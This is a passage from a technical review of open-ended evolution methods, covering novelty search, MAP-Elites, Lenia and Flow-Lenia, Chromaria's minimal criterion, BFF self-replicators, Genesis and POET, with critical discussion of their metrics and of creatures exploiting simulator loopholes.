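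Lehman and Stanley tried descriptions of 400 numbers, recording a robot's position 200 times during each attempt. Novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. They argue that chaotic behaviour generally requires a large network, so NEAT finds it late. That delay protects against randomness that a creature must generate itself, but not against randomness in the world, such as Flow-Lenia's random events. A builder can check for this problem by running the same creature several times and comparing the descriptions.

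### The goal comes back in the description

The designer no longer has to choose a goal but still has to choose how to describe behaviour, and this choice can guide the search much as a goal would. *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a description "aligned" if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. A robot's final position in a maze is highly aligned, because a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually reach the exit.

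The walking experiment has a similar bias. Both the description and the fitness function used squared distances from the starting point. Many robots fall over near the start, so one that gets further away is nearly always more novel.

Lehman and Stanley's other tests show how much the description matters:

| Description of a robot's behaviour in the hard maze | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | 39 of 40 runs solved |
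| Final position, rounded to one of 16 squares | Solved, but about three times as slowly |
| Distance from the exit (the fitness score itself) | 11 of 40 runs solved |

Describing a robot by its fitness score treats all robots at the same distance from the exit as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of it. If one robot has already stopped in a blind alley, another at the same distance on the right route doesn't count as new, so the search may discard it. Rounding a robot's position loses less information because it groups only robots that are close together.

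The maze results are still legitimate, since novelty search had to find the exit without being given its location. But an open-ended world has no particular destination, so its builder cannot choose a description of behavior that leads there. The description then determines which kinds of novelty count, as any fixed measure does.

### Local competition

A more basic problem is that rewarding new bodies doesn't ensure that they move well. *Quality Diversity* points out that looking for creatures with different numbers of legs doesn't naturally produce creatures that walk well. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, warn that a search for new bodies alone might produce creatures that never move.

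To address this, Lehman and Stanley also rewarded speed, but compared each creature only with those whose bodies were most similar. If all creatures compete with each other on speed, the fastest type of body takes over, and slow but interesting types disappear. Under local comparison, a creature built like an ant has to be fast for an ant, not as fast as a cheetah.

They tested this on Peter Krcah's system for evolving virtual creatures. Local competition produced a wider range of working bodies in a single run than competition across the whole population. Its fastest creatures were slower, however, because a population of fixed size was split among more types.

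This was the first quality-diversity algorithm, a method that keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler method called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. This gives a grid of cells, each with room for one robot. The program then works as follows:

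1. Generate some random robots, test them, and put each one in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its robot.
3. Test the copy, and find the cell that matches its height and weight.
4. If that cell is empty, or if the copy is faster than the robot already there, put the copy in the cell. Otherwise discard it.
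5. Go back to step 2.

A slow robot can therefore survive if it is the first of its kind, and nothing in another cell can displace it. The archive also serves as the population. The program only needs to look in one cell, so it doesn't have to search for nearest neighbours.

Mouret and Clune tried this on soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone". The robots evolved in earlier work by Nick Cheney and colleagues had rarely contained bone. The MAP-Elites grid had 128 by 128 cells, with the proportion of bone on one axis and the proportion of filled space on the other. Across one part of the grid, the robots changed gradually from fast two-legged "rabbits" to slow "turtles" with heavy shells.

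MAP-Elites filled much more of the grid than two ordinary evolutionary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity. Its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs, and its robots were further from the best known speeds for their cells, because it divided its search among so many cells. These results come from an early draft with only five to eight finished runs per method.

The experiment also shows that quality-diversity doesn't prevent proxy gaming. Robots that filled about 7% of the space were unusually fast. All of them were upright sheets one cube thick, a shape that moved faster because of some quirk in the simulator. MAP-Elites kept these robots, as any method that rewards speed would. But they formed a bright strip on the map of speeds, so Mouret and Clune noticed them immediately. A builder could use MAP-Elites just to look for loopholes in a simulator before starting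 a long run.

The map also helps with deception. In a separate experiment with neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four networks from the final map. The lineages had passed through many regions, so networks in one part of the map had served as stepping stones to networks in another.

The main drawback of MAP-Elites for open-ended evolution is its fixed grid. A grid of 128 by 128 has 16,384 cells, and once the reachable ones are full, the robots can only get faster. In nature, species create new niches as they fill old ones, as when beavers build ponds that other species move into. Mouret and Clune conclude that MAP-Elites "by definition, cannot exhibit open-ended evolution".

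### Breeding patterns in Lenia

Researchers have often tried these methods in Lenia because it contains so many different patterns. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) reported more than 400 species in 18 families and found many of them by interactive evolution, in which a person picks the patterns to breed from. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) automated the search and separated compact "animals" from patterns that die or spread over the whole grid.

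*Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (Faldor and Cully, 2024) introduced the Leniabreeder system. Most of the 3,117 numbers in each genome describe a pattern's starting state, and 45 set the rules of its world. The program runs each pattern alone and discards any that explode, evaporate or spread out too much.

Leniabreeder can use MAP-Elites with features such as colour, mass and speed. Depending on the features, it filled between 38.5% and 52.2% of the cells in the archive. Some cells must stay empty, because a completely black pattern has evaporated and a completely white one has exploded.

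The other option, AURORA, avoids the fixed grid by learning its own features. It trains a neural network to compress an image of a pattern into eight numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. The average of these numbers over time is the pattern's description. The network keeps training as new patterns appear, so the meaning of the eight numbers changes. Faldor and Cully mostly paired AURORA with hand-written fitness functions, but they also tried one that rewards patterns for keeping the eight numbers as constant as possible over time. They admit that this penalizes patterns that pulsate.

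In ten runs of each version, the estimated entropy of the collection, the variance of its pixels, and the total number of patterns ever added were all still rising after a million evaluations. Faldor and Cully think this suggests unbounded diversity, though they don't claim to have achieved open-endedness in theory.

The evidence for "unbounded" is weak. A running total can never fall, and it may include better versions of familiar patterns. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. The entropy estimate depends on the same neural network that guides the search. All three measure how patterns look, so they cannot show whether any pattern evolved new machinery.

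Niko Lorantos and Lee Spector built on Leniabreeder in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025). They scored each pattern on three things:

- Homeostasis is how little the pattern changes over time.
- Distinctiveness is how far its description is from the average.
- Sparsity is how few archived patterns have similar descriptions.

One pattern "dominates" another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. A pattern's fitness is higher when fewer archived patterns dominate it. This avoids having to decide how to weight stability against novelty. But a pattern with the highest score on any one objective cannot be dominated, even if it scores badly on the other two.

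Lorantos and Spector compared this ranking with rewarding homeostasis alone, using 50 runs of 2,500 generations for each:

| Average over the final patterns | Homeostasis only | Three objectives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3.268 | 3.292 | +0.73% |
| Variance of descriptions | 1.093 | 1.103 | +0.91% |
| Complexity (compressed size) | 3.861 | 3.820 | −1.06% |

All three differences were statistically significant but tiny. Both versions used AURORA, which already encourages diversity, so they were more alike than their names suggest. Lorantos and Spector interpret the lower complexity as more modular structure, but it could equally mean that the patterns were slightly simpler, since either would reduce compressed size. They have not yet applied activity statistics or the MODES toolbox, which would better test whether the ranking makes evolution more open-ended.

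Methods like these may only delay the point at which a search stalls. Even evolutionary algorithms designed for "creative divergence" soon run out of new things to find in their search space, according to an essay published by O'Reilly.

### Does nature reward novelty?

Natural selection has no archive and doesn't measure how unusual an animal is. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarize a talk in which Stanley said that rewarding novelty might be useful for some purposes but was probably not the secret of natural evolution's success. When an audience member suggested that having to enforce diversity was a sign of a badly designed algorithm, he largely agreed. He said that researchers really want interesting solutions, and that diversity has been a reasonable proxy because it is easier to define.

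Nature sometimes favours the unusual, but in a different way from novelty search. An organism that finds a new way to live may escape competition, and Lehman and Stanley cite research showing that female guppies prefer males that look unfamiliar. These advantages come from being rare now, whereas novelty search also compares a creature with an archive of earlier ones, including those that died out long ago. If an old form reappeared, guppies might prefer it because it was unfamiliar to them, but novelty search would give it a lower score because the archive already held similar creatures.

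An algorithm doesn't have to copy nature to be useful, so the objection wouldn't matter much if novelty search produced what builders want. The more serious difference is that a robot in novelty search can have offspring even if it is useless at everything, while a new kind of animal has to survive and reproduce. Lehman and Stanley had already suggested in 2011 that natural evolution might be better described as a passive search for novelty among organisms that meet a minimal criterion, which in nature is the ability to reproduce.

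## Requiring only survival or a minimum

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail requirement for reproduction, with no extra reward for exceeding it. Lehman and Stanley first used one in 2010 to fix a flaw in novelty search. To stop robots from seeking novelty outside an open maze, they proposed considering only robots that stayed inside, as Soros, Cheney and Stanley recount in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016).

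A fitness function for speed always favours the fastest walker. If creatures only have to walk one metre in ten seconds, slow walkers with odd gaits can reproduce too. In nature the criterion is the ability to reproduce, but a simulation can use a different one because the software can do the copying.

### Chromaria

*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced Chromaria, a world built around such a rule. It is a flat grid of pixels with a white background and a colourful border. Each creature's body is a coloured shape with 100 colour sensors at the front and a compass, and a neural network steers it. A creature gets one attempt to settle. If the colours under its sensors are similar enough to those of its body, it stays there for the rest of the run and can reproduce. Otherwise the program removes it.

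At first, only the border has suitable colours. Settled creatures become part of the surroundings, so later creatures can settle on top of them. A mutant with slightly different colours may then provide a place for creatures that could not have settled anywhere before.

To compare colours, the program sorts every pixel into one of eight colours and adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the ground. Suppose a body is 60% magenta and 40% blue, and the ground is 60% magenta and 40% white. The differences are 0 for magenta, 0.4 for blue and 0.4 for white, for a total of 0.8. The limit is 1, so the creature can settle. The total cannot exceed 2, because each set of shares adds up to 1, so the limit is half the maximum. Soros and Stanley call it a 12.5% difference because they treat 8 as the maximum, which makes the rule sound much stricter than it is.

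In Chromaria, parents take turns to reproduce from a queue of up to 100, and the program never ranks them. Soros and Stanley therefore say that it has no explicit competition. It still has selection, because the oldest parent leaves when a new one joins a full queue, and lineages whose children settle more often will fill more of the places.

Soros and Stanley propose four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution:

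1. Creatures must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the first creature must already meet it.
2. New creatures must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Creatures must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of creatures must have no limit in principle.

They leave open whether these conditions are sufficient. In Chromaria, they used novelty search to find a first creature that could settle at the border.

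### Testing the conditions

To test condition 2, Soros and Stanley stopped creatures from sensing one another, so settled creatures no longer offered new places to settle. They did five normal and five altered runs in each of two worlds with different border colours, stopping after 50,000 reproductions. The normal populations spread out and developed new colours, while the altered ones did neither. In one world, the variance of the creatures' positions was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the altered runs; in the other, it was 1,579 and 625.

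This result is unsurprising, because the alteration removed nearly all the places where a creature could settle. It shows that creatures in Chromaria depend on one another for new opportunities, but not that every open-ended world needs such dependence, or that the normal runs would have kept producing novelty for much longer.

Soros and colleagues later varied the strictness of the criterion in 50 runs, each with 350,000 reproductions and lasting five to seven days. They divided the possible body colours into 216 boxes, then counted how many boxes the population reached and how many separate clusters of colour it had at one time. The limits in the second column assume the same scale as in the 2014 experiment.

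| Criterion | Colour difference allowed (maximum 2) | Runs | Boxes reached | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | under 0.4 | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| Moderate | under 1 | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| Forgiving | under 2 | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| None | any | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

Under the strict criterion, the world hardly changed. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour, even though a creature fails it only if its body and the ground have no colour in common. Under every criterion, the proportion of creatures that settled successfully roughly doubled during a run.

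In the runs without a criterion, every creature reproduced, whatever it did. The populations eventually lost the ability even to try to settle, and many creatures just crashed into walls. Soros and colleagues see this as strong support for condition 1. It does show that an ability decays when nothing depends on it. The evidence about open-endedness is weaker, because it comes from one world in which the criterion was the only source of selection. The colour measures would also have been misleading on their own, since the runs without a criterion scored highest on them.

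Creatures could meet the criterion without much new machinery. In the moderate runs, some ignored colour, moved in a smooth arc and settled when they faced a certain direction. In this version, creatures were born on top of their parents, so similar colours were probably nearby. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes the Chromaria experiments as the first systematic test of such a framework in an artificial world.

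Other worlds have implicit minimal criteria. A Polyworld creature, for example, has to survive long enough to mate. Soros and colleagues suggest that these criteria may also be too strict or too lax, and they are harder to adjust than explicit ones.

### Lenia without a breeder

Most searches for creatures in Lenia run each pattern separately, and a person or program chooses which ones to breed. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) removes this outer loop. Its simulations use a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells, and each occupied cell stores 135 numbers that set the local rules. Patterns carry these numbers as they move, so different species can share a world. A pattern reproduces only if its rules make it divide. At every step, the program mutates one gene in a small area.

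Some mutants explode across the grid and destroy everything else. To prevent this, Chan imagined that empty space contains oxygen, which soaks into patterns to a fixed depth. If a pattern is too thick for oxygen to reach its middle, the program alters the genes there in a way that usually slows growth. The outcome depended on this penalty and on the mutation rate:

| Penalty | Mutation rate | Outcome |
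|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | Copies of the starting species filled the world, and evolution stopped |
| Off | High | Varied patterns appeared, then a flickering "goo" took over |
| On | Normal | Variants of the starting species appeared, then died out or gave way to patterns that expand in lines |
| On | High | Tougher patterns that expand in lines quickly took over |

Chan reports that the line-shaped patterns bypassed the penalty, presumably because a thin line has no deep interior. Selection therefore favored patterns that exploited a loophole in the rules, even though the world had no score. Chan concludes that the simulations did not achieve open-ended evolution and suggests adding energy constraints and conservation of mass.

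### Conservation of mass in Flow-Lenia

In ordinary Lenia, a cell can gain matter without any other cell losing it, so an exploding pattern gets its matter from nothing, much as Polyworld's cannibals got energy. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which matter can move but cannot be created or destroyed.

Flow-Lenia keeps Lenia's main calculation but treats the result, *U*, as a map of how attractive each place is to matter. With one kind of matter, its velocity is

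*F* = (1 − α)∇*U* − α∇*A*, where α = (*A*/β)<sup>*n*</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

Here *A* is the mass in a cell and β is a critical mass. The first term moves matter toward attractive places, and the second moves it away from crowded ones. If *n* = 2, the second term has a weight of 25% at half the critical mass and 100% at the critical mass. The program then divides each cell's matter among the cells around its destination, in fractions that add up to 1, so the total mass never changes.

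This makes explosions rare. Plantec and colleagues tried the same 105 random sets of rules in both systems. Most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, whereas in Lenia most patterns vanished or exploded.

In the evolutionary runs, matter also carries genes, which are 45 numbers that affect where it is drawn. When matter with different genes reaches the same cell, the program chooses one set of genes for all of it. The choice is random but favours the source that sent more. If one source sends 2 units and another sends 1, the first wins with probability

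*e*<sup>2</sup> / (*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>) ≈ 73%

The winning species takes over the other's matter. Because the total amount of matter is fixed, a species in the basic version can grow only in this way. Conservation therefore creates competition without any rule that ranks creatures. In Chan's Lenia world, by contrast, genes that met were averaged, so neither side won outright.

Plantec and colleagues ran the basic version five times for 500,000 steps, along with two variations. In one, creatures constantly lost mass and had to find food or take matter from others, which works as a minimal criterion. In the other, the program kept removing patches of matter and adding new random creatures. They expected both changes to increase evolutionary activity.

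Raw activity was higher in the food version and the version with random newcomers than in the basic version. But the measure gives more weight to components with more mass, and total mass could change in those two versions. When the researchers divided activity by total mass, the basic version had the highest average, although the food version had caught up by the end. The version with random newcomers was far behind.

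Even the corrected figures provide little evidence of new machinery, because Plantec and colleagues used no neutral shadow and counted any difference in the 45 numbers as a new species, even if it had no effect. Conservation doesn't prevent a takeover either. Chan describes an earlier Flow-Lenia run that began with 144 species and ended with a few species and alliances dominating the world.

### Self-replicators from random programs

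Chromaria and Chan's Lenia world each start with a creature that researchers had already evolved. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead. Its "soup" holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a simple language called BFF. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, for moving around the program, copying a byte, changing a byte or forming a loop.

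In each round, the software joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs each pair as one program, and splits it again. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners. The software never scores, adds or removes a program, so a self-replicator spreads by writing itself over others. The researchers made 1,000 runs under each of four conditions:

| Starting programs | Rounds | Runs in which replicators took over |
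|---|---|---|
| Random, with occasional mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random, with occasional mutations | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |

Replicators were therefore rarely present at the start and could arise without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

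To detect a takeover, the researchers introduced high-order entropy. For a string *s* of *n* bytes, it is

*H*(*s*) − *K*(*s*)/*n*

where *H*(*s*) is the Shannon entropy of its individual bytes and *K*(*s*) is its Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, they used compressed size in place of *K*(*s*). The result is the order that comes from how bytes are arranged, as opposed to how common each one is. For a very large soup, the approximate values in bits per byte are:

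| Contents of the soup | Entropy | Compressed size | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one program with 64 different bytes | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The measure correctly gives noise and uniformity a score of zero. But it detects repetition, not the ability to copy, so a soup that a designer filled with copies of a useless program would score as high as one filled by a replicator. It also misses any replicator that dies out before it spreads.

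An overlapping team therefore built a direct test. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, pair a program with random bytes, run it, and pair the resulting copy with new random bytes, five times in a row. They repeat the whole chain nine times and check how many bytes survive in the same positions. With this test, they could compare the soup with a search that simply generates random programs:

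| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Programs in the soup modifying one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

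The byte 64 helps because it can place the copying position exactly one program length away, at the start of the partner.

These results weaken the conclusion from 2024. Interaction found replicators faster than a search in which all bytes were equally likely, but a better mix of bytes helped much more. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, though replicators need it to spread. However, the fastest searches had an advantage because the researchers knew which bytes were instructions.

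What evolves depends heavily on the language. On a simulated Z80, a 1970s processor, early replicators copied themselves by pushing values onto a stack. They were replaced by replicators that used an instruction for copying whole blocks of memory. On a simulated Intel 8080 with one long shared memory, the replicators always seemed to be two bytes repeated, and no version with a loop appeared. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, replicators never arose. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their evidence that complexity grows after replicators take over as anecdotal.

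### Genesis and the sham control

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tested evolution without a fitness function, but the program still regulates its organisms closely. A genome of length *L* uses 0.005 × *L*<sup>1.5</sup> units of energy, so increasing the length from 100 to 200 raises energy use from 5 units to about 14. Survivors then compete on energy efficiency, resources gathered and the stability of their interactions, in a ranking that doesn't combine these into one number. The program also adjusts the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of organisms viable, and restores archived genomes when novelty falls too low.

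Sharma did 12 runs of 10,000 generations, each with 512 organisms, and gradually removed the external fitness function. Activity continued in 7 runs, meaning that at least a tenth of genome changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. Without either the adjustable constraints or the archive, more than 90% of runs failed. Genesis therefore shows that evolution can continue without a single score, but it doesn't show that evolution can continue without a designer's help.

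Phenotype complexity, measured by compression, levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. Sharma then let organisms release a long-lasting chemical into nearby cells, to test whether they could get past this limit by altering their surroundings.

Organisms used energy to release the chemical, which could affect evolution even if the chemical itself did nothing. Sharma therefore included a sham control, in which organisms could perform the same action and use the same amount of energy, but no chemical appeared. Any difference between the real and sham runs must come from the chemical or from chance. Each condition had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

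The chemical reached an average level of 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs, so the mechanism worked. But the complexity of the organisms' actions was 0.068 and phenotype complexity was zero in both sets of runs, so altering the surroundings made no measurable difference. The zero phenotype complexity is odd, given the earlier plateau of 140 to 155. The experiment cannot show whether the chemical would have helped a population that had already reached that plateau.

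The method is more useful than this result because it works for any new ability. A builder can make a sham version that performs the same action and uses the same resources but has no effect. Soros and Stanley could have improved the Chromaria test in the same way, by replacing the settled creatures with bodies from another run. The surroundings would have been just as varied but would not have depended on the creatures living there. That would have shown whether creatures need to create opportunities for one another or only need varied surroundings.

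Sharma also tried protecting new species from competition while they developed. The real and sham runs began to differ in genome size and number of species, but the experiment used only two random seeds and 500 generations, so the evidence is weak.

### Can a world without a score be gamed?

In a narrow sense, a world without a score cannot be gamed, because its organisms have no measured quantity to raise. A line-shaped pattern in Lenia, for example, isn't cheating when it survives and spreads, since that is all the world requires.

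But a builder who hoped for new machinery is no better off than with a fitness function. Each world's rules favour some ways of surviving over others, and the easiest is often dull. Lenia's penalty favoured thin lines, and the 8080's instructions favoured two-byte replicators. Fixing such a rule is much like patching a fitness function, except that the builder may take longer to notice the problem because there is no suspiciously high score.

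A minimal criterion has one advantage over a score. It doesn't give creatures extra reward for passing in a more efficient or extreme way, so unusual creatures have a better chance of surviving alongside others. This advantage shrinks if creatures that pass more reliably or quickly leave more descendants, as they do in most worlds.

The designer also has to decide which worlds to keep. Chan suggests that a person select promising episodes, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) uses measures of the whole system to explore different worlds automatically. Sharma plans to let worlds reproduce in proportion to how long they sustain complexity, which would bring back a complexity score at the level of worlds.

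Choosing among worlds usually applies less selection pressure than scoring organisms, because a designer may compare a few dozen worlds while a single run contains millions of births. But it can still mislead, because the best result may be due to luck. If 20 worlds differ only by luck and their results follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Designers should report how many worlds they tried and rerun the chosen one with new random seeds.

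## Evolving the problems together with the solvers

Even a good search stalls when its environment poses no new challenges. In a fixed maze, novelty search eventually produces robots that stop at every point a robot can reach, and after that no further ability is needed. In coevolution, two or more populations, such as problems and solvers, set the conditions for each other's evolution. This removes the limit because the problems change too. As solvers improve, harder problems become usable, which gives the solvers something new to adapt to.

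Competition alone doesn't produce open-endedness if the task stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that no amount of playing Go against better opponents will produce a machine that writes poetry. They argue that the environment has to evolve too.

### Mazes and maze solvers

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with neural networks that navigated them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The program didn't measure novelty or keep an archive, yet a single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them.

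The two rules allow a form of collusion, in which problem and solver both succeed by staying simple. If the population includes a very simple maze, every network can qualify by solving it, and the maze qualifies too.

A later version therefore limits how many networks can qualify on the same maze. If 20 networks can solve the simplest maze and the limit is 5, only 5 of them qualify there, and the other 15 have to solve a different maze to reproduce. In the talk that Millhouse and colleagues summarize, Stanley said that the limit stopped the solvers from converging on the easiest maze and led to harder and more varied mazes.

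The cap resembles an older method called resource sharing, in which a solver gets more credit for a problem that few others can solve. Werfel and Mitchell combined this method with coevolving problems in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*. But the cap applies to each maze separately, so 20 nearly identical easy mazes would still support 100 networks. Anyone using the cap should check that the mazes differ substantially.

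Minimal criterion coevolution has two other limits, according to Wang and colleagues. Once a network solves a maze, nothing rewards it for solving the maze better. The program also discards any new maze that no current network can solve, even if one could solve it after a little training.

### How POET works

Wang and colleagues designed POET to overcome both limits. Its solvers are two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. Each walker has a neural network with 24 inputs, including ten distance readings, and four outputs that drive its hips and knees. A short list of numbers describes each terrain's ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

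A walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using a lot of force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. The program optimizes the walkers at every iteration and carries out the other steps at intervals:

1. Choose parents from the terrains whose walkers score at least 200. Make 512 children by changing some of the parents' numbers, and give each child a copy of its parent's walker.
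2. Discard any child on which the copied walker scores below 50 or above 300, because it is too hard or too easy.
3. Rank the remaining children by novelty, calculated as in novelty search but from the terrains' numbers instead of from behaviour.
4. Starting with the most novel child, test all the current walkers on it and keep the best. Admit the child if the score is still between 50 and 300, up to a limit on new terrains. If there are now too many terrains, remove the oldest.
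5. Optimize each walker on its own terrain. The program tests 512 slightly altered versions of its network and shifts the network toward the ones that scored well.
6. Test every walker on all the other terrains, both as it is and after one step of optimization there. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

A score of 50 is far below the 230 needed to solve a terrain, so the program can admit a terrain that no walker has solved yet and give the walkers time to learn.

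### A gait that came back

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which worked well enough that optimization never got it to stand up. At iteration 400, the algorithm added small stumps to a copy of the flat terrain and put a copy of the kneeling walker there. This walker kept tripping, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps.

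At iteration 1,175, a copy of the standing walker replaced the kneeling one on flat ground. Further optimization there made its gait faster and more efficient. With 3,000 iterations of optimization, the standing gait scored 349 and the kneeling gait 309. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfer and gave the kneeling walker 3,000 more iterations, its gait hardly changed.

Training on ground with stumps led to a better way of walking on ground without them. A designer who wanted a fast walker for flat ground would probably not have thought of adding obstacles.

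Transfer was also necessary for the hardest terrains. Wang and colleagues ran the program three times without it, and none of the runs solved a terrain in their most difficult category. In the normal runs, about 50% of the attempts to replace a resident succeeded, but many of these were probably due to noise. A stricter rule later reduced the success rate to 22%, and the program still solved terrains of the same difficulty with about 20% less computation.

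In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) adapted POET to a two-dimensional game and grouped similar levels into "species". Transfers between species were rare but crucial to the system's success.

### Direct optimization and hand-made curricula

Wang and colleagues also tried to train new walkers directly on five terrains that POET had created and solved. They used the same optimization method, with five runs per terrain and up to 16,000 steps in each run:

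| Terrain | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's walkers scored at least 230 in each environment. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

A fairer comparison is with a curriculum, a series of tasks that gradually become harder. Wang and colleagues started a walker on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings slightly toward a target terrain each time the walker scored 200. They sorted the targets by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide, and roughness of at least 4.5.

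| Thresholds met | Average iterations POET needed | Result of the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| One | 638 | Often solved |
| Two | 1,180 | Fell short |
| Three | 2,178 | Fell well short |

This is good evidence that a single path of increasing difficulty can miss useful stepping stones. But the comparison favours POET, because every target was a terrain that POET had already solved. The experiments did not test POET on a terrain chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The curriculum's computing budget also covered only the work that led to the target, and left out POET's training of walkers on many other terrains. POET is therefore more useful for producing many different skills than for producing a particular one.

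### Enhanced POET

The original POET compared terrains by their list of obstacle settings, so a new kind of world would need a new list. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them. The program tests all current and archived walkers on each terrain, limits very high and very low scores, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two terrains is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

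For example, suppose three walkers get these scores:

| Walker | Flat ground: score (rank) | Gentle hill: score (rank) | Stumps: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | 290 (0.5) | 250 (0.5) | 60 (−0.5) |
| Walks upright | 270 (0) | 230 (0) | 140 (0) |
| Lifts its feet high | 200 (−0.5) | 180 (−0.5) | 220 (0.5) |

The walkers rank in the same order on the flat ground and the hill, so the distance between the two is 0, even though they look different. The ranking reverses on the stumps, which puts them at a distance of √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.4, from both. The method needs no information about hills or stumps. In the original obstacle world, it took about 82% more computing than the hand-made comparison to reach the same variety and difficulty, which seems reasonable for a method that works in other worlds. However, it can detect a new kind of challenge only if the existing walkers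 differ in how well they handle it.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start out simple and can become more intricate as mutations add neurons and connections to the network.

A repeat of the comparisons used 15 terrains from early, middle and late in five runs. Direct optimization solved none of the late terrains, even with a second training method. A curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target terrain also did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late terrains.

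### What ANNECS counts

To measure whether a run keeps producing new challenges, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too hard nor too easy when it first appears, judged against every walker produced in the run so far.
- A walker later solves it.

Unsolvable terrains add nothing to the count, and neither do terrains that an old walker can handle easily. Over five runs of each system, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. For Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder terrains that took longer to learn.

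ANNECS doesn't count new abilities that appear on old terrains, so the change from kneeling to standing on flat ground would have added nothing. It also counts a terrain that requires a minor adjustment the same as one that requires a new skill. A walker that could cross any terrain would be a remarkable result, but it would stop the count from rising.

The count is easiest to inflate when walkers are narrow specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one run on its first 80 terrains and found no generalists. Walkers often failed even on terrains older than their own. Suppose each walker has learned only the exact spacing of its own stumps. They would all fail if the stumps moved slightly, and retraining one would raise the count by one. The program could repeat this as long as it had new spacings to try, without any walker learning a new skill.

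POET admits terrains by a test very similar to the one ANNECS uses, so the ANNECS count is not an independent check on POET. A builder could train a separate walker on all the earlier terrains and count a new terrain only if that walker fails on it. This would exclude most small rearrangements of earlier terrains.

### Digital Red Queen

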